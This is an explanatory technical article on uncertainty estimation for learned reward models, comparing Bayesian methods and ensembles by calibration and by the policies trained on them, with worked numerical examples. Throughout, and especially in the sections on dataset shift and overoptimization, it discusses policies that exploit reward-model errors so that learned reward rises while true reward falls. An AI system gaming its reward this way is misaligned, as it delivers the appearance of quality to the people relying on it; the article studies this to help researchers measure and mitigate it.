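# Bayesian reward models and ensembles compared on calibration and on the policies they train

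## Learned rewards, their errors and how they are measured

A reward model is a learned function that scores an episode, a state or a text response in place of a human or expert. Reinforcement learning needs such scores because it trains a policy (the program that picks actions or writes responses) to collect as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula, but people can judge the results. Researchers therefore collect judgments, fit a reward model to them and train the policy on the model's scores. Those scores are wrong in places, and training tends to move the policy towards errors that raise its score. Several statistical methods estimate where a reward model may be wrong. Researchers can test these methods by checking the estimates themselves or the resulting policies, and the two tests may disagree.

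### Few labels, many episodes

Labels are scarce because experts have limited time to provide them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose user would need a few hours to judge one result properly, and so could not do this for every training episode. The paper calls this setting semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. One approach it lists is to train a model on the labeled episodes, use it to estimate the reward for the rest, and give less weight to estimates with lower confidence. Text also takes a long time to label. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) calculated that 100,000 comparisons between summaries, at five minutes each, would take over four years of full-time work.

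In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm on four tasks, such as putting an object into a box. Each task had a log of about 8,000 episodes, but only 16 to 47 of them had step-by-step success labels. The simulator's true reward supplied these labels in place of an expert. The team trained a classifier on camera images, used it to score every episode in the log, and then trained a policy on the scored log without further interaction with the arm.

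### Learning from comparisons

The robot-arm labels are absolute: this step succeeded, that one failed. For text, people often find it easier to choose between two responses than to grade one, so most reward models for language learn from pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the labeled pairs. If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the model's probability for the observed choice is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. Adding 5 to every score gives 6.2 and 5.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the loss doesn't change. The same holds for any constant, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt.

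This does no harm when a single model ranks responses to one prompt, but it matters a great deal for an ensemble, meaning several reward models trained separately whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. Two members could agree on every comparison and still differ by 5 points on every response, and someone who simply compared their raw scores would mistake that gap for uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models that trained no policies, uses the same fix for its ensembles and warns that practitioners often miss it. Absolute labels like those for the robot arm avoid the problem because they determine the constant.

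### How policy training shifts the data

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later scores. In the robot-arm case, some shift exists before the reward model is used to train a policy, because the labeled episodes are successful demonstrations, while the log also contains scripted, random and half-trained behavior, much of which fails.

Policy training then adds more error. Every update makes high-scoring behavior more common, whether the score comes from real quality or from an error in the behavior's favor. Training on a fixed log gives extra weight to the episodes with such errors. Online training adds to the problem because the policy produces new episodes for the reward model to score, and these differ more and more from the labeled ones.

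Eisenstein and colleagues showed that reward models can score almost equally well on familiar data and still disagree about which outputs are best. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models, crossing five random seeds for pretraining (the initial training on general text) with five for fine-tuning on the task. Accuracy on held-out data varied little among the 25. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 candidate summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Training a policy by reinforcement learning against one of the models lowered the agreement between them further, most when the policy was free to move far from its starting point.

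### Optimizing too far

Overoptimization is the stage of training in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

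Error in a learned reward does not by itself explain why the true reward would fall as a policy is optimized against it. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise are both normally distributed. A response whose learned reward is one point above average then has an expected true reward Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)) of a point above average, or half a point if the variances are equal. The learned reward overstates the improvement, but the expected true reward keeps rising with it. Gao and colleagues note that a decline requires errors of some other kind. Errors that grow as the policy moves away from the labeled data are a natural candidate.

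Two common ways to optimize against a reward model are best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning updates the weights. For both methods, researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far the new policy has moved from the starting policy. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the log of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy.

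For best-of-n this distance has a neat formula. Order all possible responses by learned reward, and let u be the share of the starting policy's probability at or below a given response. A single draw has u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density comes to

log n − (n−1)/n

Many papers have treated this formula as the exact KL distance. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. With n = 100 the formula gives 3.6, but even a policy that always returns the good response is only log 2, or 0.69, away. The formula is close when each response is so improbable that the n draws hardly ever repeat, which is plausible for long texts and moderate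 n. It also shows that the distance grows slowly with n. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, went up to n = 12,500, for which the formula gives only about 8.4.

Reinforcement learning can travel much further, so practitioners usually add a KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy moves from its start. The objective becomes

average learned reward − β · KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

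and its exact optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β = 0.5, one extra point of learned reward multiplies a response's odds by about 7.4. It does so whether the point reflects quality or a mistake by the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues make essentially this objection: the penalty limits the distance but does nothing about the errors, and where an improvement is certain one would *want* the policy to move. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup the penalty worked like stopping early. The true reward depended only on the distance reached, with or without a penalty, although they caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

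Their curves have simple shapes. Write d for the square root of the KL distance, and a and b for coefficients fitted to each setup. The true reward gained is then

- d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n
- d · (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and then declines more slowly. The team chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same gain, so equal KL distances under the two methods do not represent equal amounts of optimization.

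How far one can safely optimize against a learned reward depends on the number of labels. Below about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance at every model size. Above that threshold more data helped, but the team found no clean law for how much. The threshold does not carry over directly to the robot arm, where a few dozen episodes of up to 400 steps contain thousands of labels, though neighboring steps look much alike.

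In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance allowed. The log M term arises because their model treats rewards as independent Gaussian draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels carry no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the maximum of m Gaussian draws grows only like √(2 log m).

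They tested the data part of the law with single reward models and no uncertainty estimates, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Over that range √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Because the first two fit almost equally well, the slow growth looks secure but its exact form is less certain. The same slow growth appeared when noise flipped a third of the labels. In practice, this suggests letting K grow in step with log M, so that a policy trained with few labels stays close to the starting policy.

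### Missing data and noisy labels

A reward model's prediction for a pair of responses can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, and more labels would reduce it. Label noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is randomness in the judgments themselves. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%, and they deliberately mislabeled 25% of their simulated comparisons to imitate this noise.

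The variance of a yes-or-no label is the sum of two parts, noise and the spread between the models. If four reward models all give response A a 0.5 probability of being preferred to response B, the label's variance is 0.25, and all of it is noise because the models' predictions are the same. If two models give 0.1 and two give 0.9, the average and the total variance are unchanged, but the spread between the models accounts for 0.16 of the variance and noise for only 0.09. More labels would reduce the spread but not the noise, so they would remove most of the variance in the second case and none in the first.

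A single averaged probability cannot distinguish pairs on which people disagree from pairs the model knows too little about. Gleave and Irving let a model request labels for the pairs where its probability was closest to even, and it learned no faster than with randomly chosen pairs. They suspect that the model requested labels for pairs on which people disagree. Gaussian processes, Laplace approximations, variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles can separately estimate epistemic uncertainty, the part due to the model's lack of knowledge. A conservative score then lowers the reward where that part is large.

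### Three measures of success

Studies of these methods report three kinds of result. Expected calibration error measures how closely the reward model's predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, on average. Rank correlation between uncertainty and error measures whether the model is more uncertain on the items where its errors are larger. The true reward of the final policy measures how well the policy performs after being trained on the reward model.

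Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the episodes given a success probability of 0.8 should succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gap between mean probability and observed frequency across bins, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose a reward model assigns success probabilities to ten robot-arm episodes and an expert then checks which episodes succeeded.

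| Bin | Stated probabilities | Expert's verdicts | Mean probability | Success rate | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | fail, fail, success | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.23 × 0.3 = 0.07 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.30, 0.40 | fail, success | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.60, 0.70 | success, fail | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | success, fail, success | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 × 0.3 = 0.07 |

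The ECE is 0.20. The model is overconfident, since its predictions are too low at the bottom of the range and too high at the top. The ECE alone does not show this because, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) notes, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With all ten predictions in one bin, the mean probability is 0.5 and five of ten episodes succeeded, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each prediction, the ECE is 0.41, most of which comes from chance in single outcomes. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning underestimates the true calibration error and that the measured value rises with the number of bins. ECE values from studies with different bins are therefore hard to compare. In pairwise comparisons, neither response is naturally "first", so *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders.

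A useless model can also have a low ECE. A model that gave every episode in the table a probability of 0.5 would have a perfect ECE of 0, but it could not tell a success from a failure.

Rank correlation is the Spearman correlation between individual items' rankings by stated uncertainty and by actual error. A value of 1 means that the two rankings match, and 0 means that stated uncertainty gives no information about error. For example, if five episodes ordered from least to most uncertain have error ranks of 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, where 1 is the smallest error, the correlation is 0.8.

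Gleave and Irving tested ensembles of language reward models, the only uncertainty method they ran. The ensembles' averaged predictions were well calibrated against human labels. To measure error on single items they needed true probabilities, so they trained one model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on a subset it had labeled. The correlation between the ensembles' disagreement and their error never exceeded 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. For a conservative score, this weak correlation would matter more than the good calibration. Such a score lowers rewards item by item, so well-calibrated averages help little if it penalizes the wrong responses.

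For the last measure, true reward comes from the simulator for a robot arm, and from human judges or a larger reward model for text. Konyushkova and colleagues compared this measure with the quality of the reward model, although their models gave no uncertainty estimate and they measured classification quality rather than calibration. Better classifiers tended to train better policies, and very high classification scores reliably indicated a good policy. Below that level, it was hard to identify the best reward model in advance, and some poor classifiers still trained useful policies.

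The learning algorithm also mattered. The team gave the same learned reward to two algorithms, CRR and D4PG. CRR reached reasonably high scores on all four tasks, but D4PG failed to learn a useful policy, although it had reached reasonable scores on two of the tasks with the true reward. They tentatively suggest that reward errors can do less harm to CRR because it mostly imitates logged actions and uses the reward only to decide which ones to favor.

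## How each method estimates its own uncertainty

All five methods attach a variance to each reward estimate. Training tends to move the policy toward episodes far from the labeled ones, where the variance matters most and the methods differ most. Given the same four labels, they return variances between 0 and 25 for the same distant episode.

### An example with an exact answer

Suppose a single feature x describes each robot-arm episode. An expert has scored four episodes, at x = −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and each score happened to equal x. The label noise has variance 0.1. The reward model must score episodes at x = 0, 5 and 10. The expert has not scored any episodes beyond x = 1, so the true reward at x = 5 could be almost anything.

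The simplest model is a line through the origin, r(x) = wx. A Bayesian treatment starts from a prior, a distribution over w before any labels arrive, here a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Bayes' rule reweights each value of w by how probable it makes the labels, and the result is the posterior. With Gaussian noise the posterior is also Gaussian, and its precision (one over the variance) is a sum:

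1 + (1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1) / 0.1 = 26

The posterior mean of w is 25/26, or 0.96, so the reward estimate is 0.96x. Its variance is x²/26, which is 0 at x = 0, 0.96 at x = 5 and 3.85 at x = 10. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes, notes that a linear model's uncertainty always grows with the size of the input in this way.

The variance is zero at x = 0 because every line in the model passes through the origin. No episode there has a label, so the zero doesn't come from the data. Adding an intercept with the same prior would raise the variance there to 1/41, or about 0.024.

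The variance formula does not include the expert's scores. Scores scattered far from any line would also have given x²/26, unless someone had re-estimated the noise. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (Do, Ajenifuja and colleagues, 2025) points out the same property for Gaussian processes. In both cases the variance depends on which inputs have labels, so a model that fits badly can still have a small variance.

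### Laplace approximations

Neural networks have no exact posterior that anyone can compute. The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the ordinary way, whose weights θ* are the most probable ones under the posterior. It then expands the log posterior around θ* to second order, which turns the posterior into a Gaussian. The covariance is the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, also replace the network by its linear approximation around θ*, which gives

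- estimate: r(x) at the weights θ*
- variance: g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x), where g(x) is the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights

In the example, the negative log posterior is Σ(y − wx)²/0.2 + w²/2 plus a constant. This is quadratic in w, with a second derivative of 26 everywhere, so its second-order expansion is exact and the Laplace approximation gives the true posterior.

This exactness no longer holds when the labels come from comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each comparison adds curvature p(1 − p) times the outer product of the feature difference with itself, where p is the predicted probability of the observed choice. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when p is 0.9. Because p depends on the weights, the curvature does too. *RewardUQ* fits a Bayesian linear layer on top of a language model's embedding (the feature vector the model computes for a text)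 and sets every such factor to 1 to save computation. This overstates the curvature from each comparison by a factor of at least four. Rescaling the standard deviation can correct an overstatement common to all comparisons, but it cannot restore the differences between even and lopsided ones.

For a network with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers apply Laplace to a small subset of the weights. One option is the final linear layer, where H has about 17 million entries if the layer's input is a 4,096-number embedding. Yang and colleagues instead use the weights of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen network. Neither version requires retraining or changes the reward estimates.

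Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that Gaussian uncertainty over a network's weights, even over the last layer alone, keeps the predicted probability of a class from climbing to 1 far from the data. ReLU units pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, so the network is piecewise linear. Far enough in any direction, it stays on one linear piece, where the output and its standard deviation both grow linearly. As a result, the predicted probability levels off below 1.

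The limit can still be very close to 1. If the model in the example predicts whether the episode at x beats the one at 0, fixing w at 0.96 gives a probability of 0.992 at x = 5. Averaging over the posterior lowers this to 0.984, but the averaged probability approaches 0.9996 as x grows. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) makes the general criticism that confidence approaches a constant that may be far from one half. A larger prior variance lowers the constant, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that it also lowers confidence on familiar data.

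Language models usually normalize their embeddings to a similar length, so text far from the training data rarely has a longer embedding. With a last-layer Laplace approximation, the variance then has a ceiling equal to the squared length of the embedding divided by the prior precision. The variance comes close to this ceiling when the embedding points in a direction in which the labeled comparisons never varied. Even a very unfamiliar response gets a small variance if its embedding resembles those in the labeled comparisons.

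### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, with no weights in between. Its kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the rewards of two episodes go together. Let K hold the kernel values between all pairs of labeled episodes, k* those between the query and each labeled episode, y the labels and σ² the noise variance. With a prior mean of zero, the formulas in *Healing Products of Gaussian Processes* (2021) become

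- estimate: k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y
- variance: k(x, x) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

The variance at a query is its prior value minus an amount that depends on the query's similarity to the labeled episodes. With the squared-exponential kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²) and length-scale ℓ = 1, similarity quickly approaches zero as distance grows. The variance is 0.09 at x = 0, 0.60 at 2, 0.97 at 3 and 1.00 at both 5 and 10. The estimated reward also falls, from 0.87 at x = 1 to less than 0.001 at x = 5. Far from the labels, this model therefore returns to its prior, with reward 0 and variance 1.

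This behavior comes from the kernel. The linear model above is also a Gaussian process, with kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, but its variance grows without limit. The variance also depends on the length-scale, and with ℓ = 5 instead of 1, it is 0.45 at x = 5. Four labels within two units of one another provide little evidence for choosing between those length-scales, so much of the estimated uncertainty at a distant episode depends on the choice of kernel.

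Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) fitted a Gaussian process to comparisons, including some between a robot arm's mini-golf shots, in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. Each shot was described by its speed and angle. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the comparisons, so the team changed the kernel to fix the reward at 0 at one arbitrary point. The variance there is 0 by construction, as it is at the origin in the linear model. Comparisons also make the posterior non-Gaussian, so the team used a Laplace approximation, this time over the rewards of the compared trajectories instead of over weights.

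Training time grows with the cube of the number of labeled items, and N comparisons involve up to 2N of them. This is manageable for a few dozen robot episodes. For 62,000 text comparisons, about the size of *RewardUQ*'s main training set, K alone would take about 120 gigabytes in double precision. Approximations exist, but without them Gaussian processes suit small sets of labels and a few features.

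### Variational inference

Variational inference approximates the posterior over the weights with a simpler distribution, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. Training adjusts the parameters of this distribution to minimize the KL divergence from it to the posterior. To score an episode, one draws many sets of weights and computes the reward under each. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) takes the average of these rewards as the estimate and their sample variance as the uncertainty. Each weight needs a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of trained parameters, and each draw requires a separate pass through the network.

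With a single weight there are no correlations to ignore, and the fit recovers x²/26 exactly. The trouble starts with two. Suppose the reward is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, each weight has prior variance 1, and the two features had equal values in all four labeled episodes. The labels then determine the sum w₁ + w₂ quite well but hardly constrain how it splits. The posterior precision matrix is

[26 25; 25 26]

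and inverting it gives each weight a variance of 26/51, or 0.51. The best independent fit gives each weight only 1/26, or 0.04. As *Beyond prediction* (2015) shows for Gaussians in general, the fitted variance is the reciprocal of the diagonal entry of the precision matrix, which never exceeds the true variance. It is the variance that w₁ would have if someone knew w₂ exactly. Geometrically, the posterior is a long diagonal ridge, and the KL objective heavily penalizes any probability placed off the ridge. A bell curve aligned with the axes can stay on it only by being narrow both ways.

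Small weight variances do not always mean small reward variances. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, studied linear models of exactly this kind. In the example, the two posteriors give:

| Features of the episode | Exact variance | Independent fit |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5), features equal as in the labels | 0.98 | 1.92 |
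| (5, −5), features opposed | 50 | 1.92 |

The independent fit gives twice the exact variance in the direction the labels cover and 1/26 of it in the direction they don't. Odgers and colleagues prove that this pattern is general for their linear models. On inputs distributed like the training data, the fitted variance is on average at least as large as the exact variance. Across the principal directions of the posterior, the ratios of fitted to exact variance always average 1, so if the fit overestimates the variance in one direction, it must underestimate it in another.

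They also consider rescaling the fitted covariance by a temperature T. A T below 1 corrects the excess variance on familiar inputs, but a T above 1 works better on unfamiliar ones. In the example, T would have to be 0.51 for the first episode and 26 for the second. Tuning T on held-out episodes with equal features would give 0.51, which would understate the variance at (5, −5) by a factor of 51. A policy that can vary the two features separately could move in that direction.

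*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) uses variational inference without a distribution over weights. Its reward model takes some example comparisons as input and outputs a utility u and a confidence score s for each new response. The preference probability for a pair of responses follows a Beta distribution whose mean is σ(u₁ − u₂) and whose concentration τ grows with the two confidence scores. The variance is mean × (1 − mean) / (τ + 1), and one pass through the network gives both the mean and the variance.

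This formula doesn't measure how far a pair is from the labeled data. Hong and colleagues show that, with a uniform prior and N example comparisons, their loss is minimized exactly when τ = 2 + N/λ, where λ is a fixed setting. This value is the same for familiar and unfamiliar pairs. A trained network may produce a different value, but its confidence on unfamiliar text is then also an extrapolation.

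### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposes leaving it on at prediction time and running the network T times with different random masks. The mean of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance, plus a constant for label noise, is the uncertainty estimate. The paper derives this method as a form of variational inference. A network already trained with dropout needs no change, and the T passes can run in parallel.

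For the single-weight model, dropout at rate 0.5 sets the output to 0 half the time and to 2wx otherwise, where the factor of 2 keeps the average at wx. The variance, w²x², grows with distance from the origin, much as the linear model's does, but its formula doesn't include the number of labels. Training with this dropout on the four scores, without weight decay, gives w = 0.5. The variance is then x²/4, or 6.25 at x = 5 and 25 at x = 10.

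If the expert scores 100 times as many episodes, at the same four feature values and with the same results, the exact posterior variance at x = 5 falls from 0.96 to 0.01. The dropout variance stays at 6.25, because w = 0.5 still minimizes the average loss. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for any network and loss: copying the dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They concede that the case is somewhat contrived, and later versions of dropout tune the rate from data. But at a fixed rate, the spread depends heavily on the architecture. If 100 units with independent masks share the weight equally, the variance drops to a hundredth of its value with no new labels.

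### Ensembles and their diversity

An ensemble of K reward models gives

- estimate: the mean of r₁(x), …, r_K(x)
- variance: the sum of squared differences from that mean, divided by K − 1

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends an ensemble of five networks by default. For numerical labels, each network also estimates the label noise, which is separate from the spread between the networks' predictions. Five networks give only a rough estimate of that spread. If their predictions are independent and Gaussian, the standard deviation of the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance.

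Training an ensemble of K models takes K times as much compute as training one, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes, and scoring takes K passes. *RewardUQ* reduces the compute by training several small networks on one frozen embedding, or several LoRA adapters on one language model.

The meaning of the spread depends on what makes the members differ. Different random seeds give each member different initial weights and a different order of training examples, which can lead deep networks to different solutions. But in the linear example, the training loss has only one minimum, so every seed ends at w = 0.96 and the ensemble variance is 0 at every x.

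The classic remedy is to train each member on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn with replacement and is the same size as the original set. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that for large datasets such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and in their experiments this loss made deep ensembles worse. Resampling would not help in the linear example either, because the four scores lie exactly on a line. Without weight decay, every resample gives w = 1, and the members still agree everywhere.

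Osband and colleagues found a way to train an ensemble that reproduces the exact posterior for linear models with Gaussian noise. Each member trains on labels with fresh random noise added and is penalized for moving away from its own random weight, drawn from the prior. In the example, the noise contributes 25/676 to the variance of w and the prior draws contribute 1/676, for a total of 1/26.

The prior draws contribute a small share here, but they matter where labels are missing. Suppose a second feature was 0 in all four labeled episodes. The labels then carry no information about its weight, so noisy or resampled labels cannot make the members disagree about it, and ordinary weight decay sets it to 0 in every member. The ensemble variance along this feature is 0, while the exact answer is the full prior variance of 1. With prior draws, each member keeps its own random weight, which gives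 the correct spread.

For deep networks, Osband and colleagues add a fixed, untrained random network to each member. Training makes the rest of the member cancel the random network's output at the labeled inputs, but some of that output usually remains elsewhere. *RewardUQ* instead penalizes each small network for moving away from its own starting weights. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) addresses the same weakness of the bootstrap by adding examples from a prior distribution that covers regions without training data.

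The members of a deep ensemble without such additions can extrapolate alike. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent quickly become linear along any direction beyond the training range. Members that fit the same labels near the edge of that range may therefore have similar slopes beyond it. Networks with smooth activations do not necessarily behave differently. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that the output of a network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, also diverged on both sides of the data. Members can also extrapolate alike because they learn from the same flawed labels. If the longer response won every labeled comparison, every member can learn to reward length, and none will penalize a response ten times longer than any in the data.

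Ensemble members built on the same pretrained language model share its features. If that model represents a good and a bad response identically, each small network trained on its frozen embedding will give both responses the same score, regardless of seed. Adapters can change the features, but Yang and colleagues cite a criticism that the members of ordinary LoRA ensembles are still too similar. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained each member separately, which gives it its own features from the start. This takes by far the most compute of any source of diversity, and all members still learn from the same preference labels.

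For the original four labels and one feature, the results are:

| Method | Estimate at 5 | Variance at 0 | Variance at 5 | Variance at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, exact or Laplace | 4.81 | 0 | 0.96 | 3.85 |
| Linear model, variational | 4.81 | 0 | 0.96 | 3.85 |
| Gaussian process, ℓ = 1 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 2.50 | 0 | 6.25 | 25 |
| Ensemble, seeds only | 4.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
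| Large ensemble, noisy labels and prior draws | 4.81 | 0 | 0.96 | 3.85 |

### From variance to reward

A policy needs a single number per episode, so the estimate and its uncertainty have to be combined. Yang and colleagues list three rules that Coste and colleagues applied to ensembles: the mean, the worst case (the minimum over members) and a mean lowered for uncertainty. For their own Laplace model they subtract either k times the standard deviation or k times the variance. With a multiplier of 1, the linear model and the Gaussian process give these scores:

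| Score | Linear model at x = 1, 5, 10 | Gaussian process at x = 1, 5, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.96, 4.81, 9.62 | 0.87, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Expected minimum of five posterior draws | 0.73, 3.67, 7.33 | 0.56, −1.16, −1.16 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.77, 3.83, 7.65 | 0.60, −1.00, −1.00 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.92, 3.85, 5.77 | 0.80, −1.00, −1.00 |

Under the Gaussian process, every rule keeps the policy near the labeled range, even the plain mean, because the mean fades to 0 away from the labels. In the linear model, the mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to x, so subtracting the standard deviation only makes the slope less steep. Unless the multiplier on the standard deviation exceeds 4.9, the policy can keep raising its score by moving outwards. The last score subtracts the variance, which grows with x², so it does eventually fall, but only beyond x = 12.5, more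 than twelve times as far out as any label.

The minimum score across an ensemble behaves much like the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. For Gaussian members the expected multiple is 0.85 with three members, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten, so adding members increases the penalty for disagreement. The minimum also depends on the arbitrary constant that training on comparisons leaves in each member's rewards. If one member's scores are all far below the others', that member sets every minimum, and the ensemble reduces to a single model.

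Variance is in squared reward units, so the effect of subtracting λ times the variance depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling all rewards doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a λ tuned for one reward model may be far too strong or too weak for another. With equal multipliers, the variance penalty is smaller than the standard deviation penalty when the standard deviation is below 1 and larger when it is above 1.

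Yang and colleagues also combine the Laplace approximation with an ensemble. They calculate the variance of the members' mean estimate by summing the members' Laplace variances and dividing by n², where n is the number of members. For five members with variance 1 each, the variance of the mean is 0.2. This calculation assumes that the members' errors are independent, which is doubtful because the members share pretraining and labels. It also leaves out the disagreement between the members' estimates.

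If the posterior were correct, choosing the highest posterior mean would maximize expected reward without any of these penalties. A penalty makes sense if the posterior may be wrong, or if avoiding bad outcomes is worth a lower average reward. However, each penalty is computed for one episode at a time, so it ignores correlations between episodes' rewards. In the linear model, the rewards at x = 9 and x = 10 have variances of 3.12 and 3.85, but their difference has a variance of only 1/26, because both depend on the same uncertain slope. Under the model, x = 10 therefore almost certainly has the higher reward. Yet with λ = 2, the mean minus λ times the variance is higher at x = 9.

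## Calibration tests on fixed data

With four labels and one feature, researchers can compute the exact posterior and check each method against it. They can't do this for a neural network, so they compare its predictions with labels held back from training. These tests don't require training a policy, so they take little enough compute to cover many methods, model sizes and kinds of distribution shift.

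### Distorted photos and scrambled advertisements

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift. They trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on increasingly distorted versions of it. They distorted photos from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. For Criteo, a set of 37 million online ad records labeled by whether the user clicked, they replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values.

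The team tested Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and ensembles of ten networks, along with versions of dropout and variational inference that take less compute because they treat only the last layer as uncertain. The baselines included a single ordinary network and the same network with temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by one constant fitted on held-out data. The team did not test a Laplace approximation. The table gives the median ECE over the distorted test sets, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of those sets exceeded.

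| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Dropout, last layer | 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.100 / 0.136 |
| Variational | 0.064 / 0.187 | no result | 0.254 / 0.254 |
| Variational, last layer | 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.127 / 0.162 |
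| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

On photos, dropout performed about as well as the ensemble under typical distortion but much worse under strong distortion. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no similar gain, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from its size alone. An ensemble of five members gave most of the benefit.

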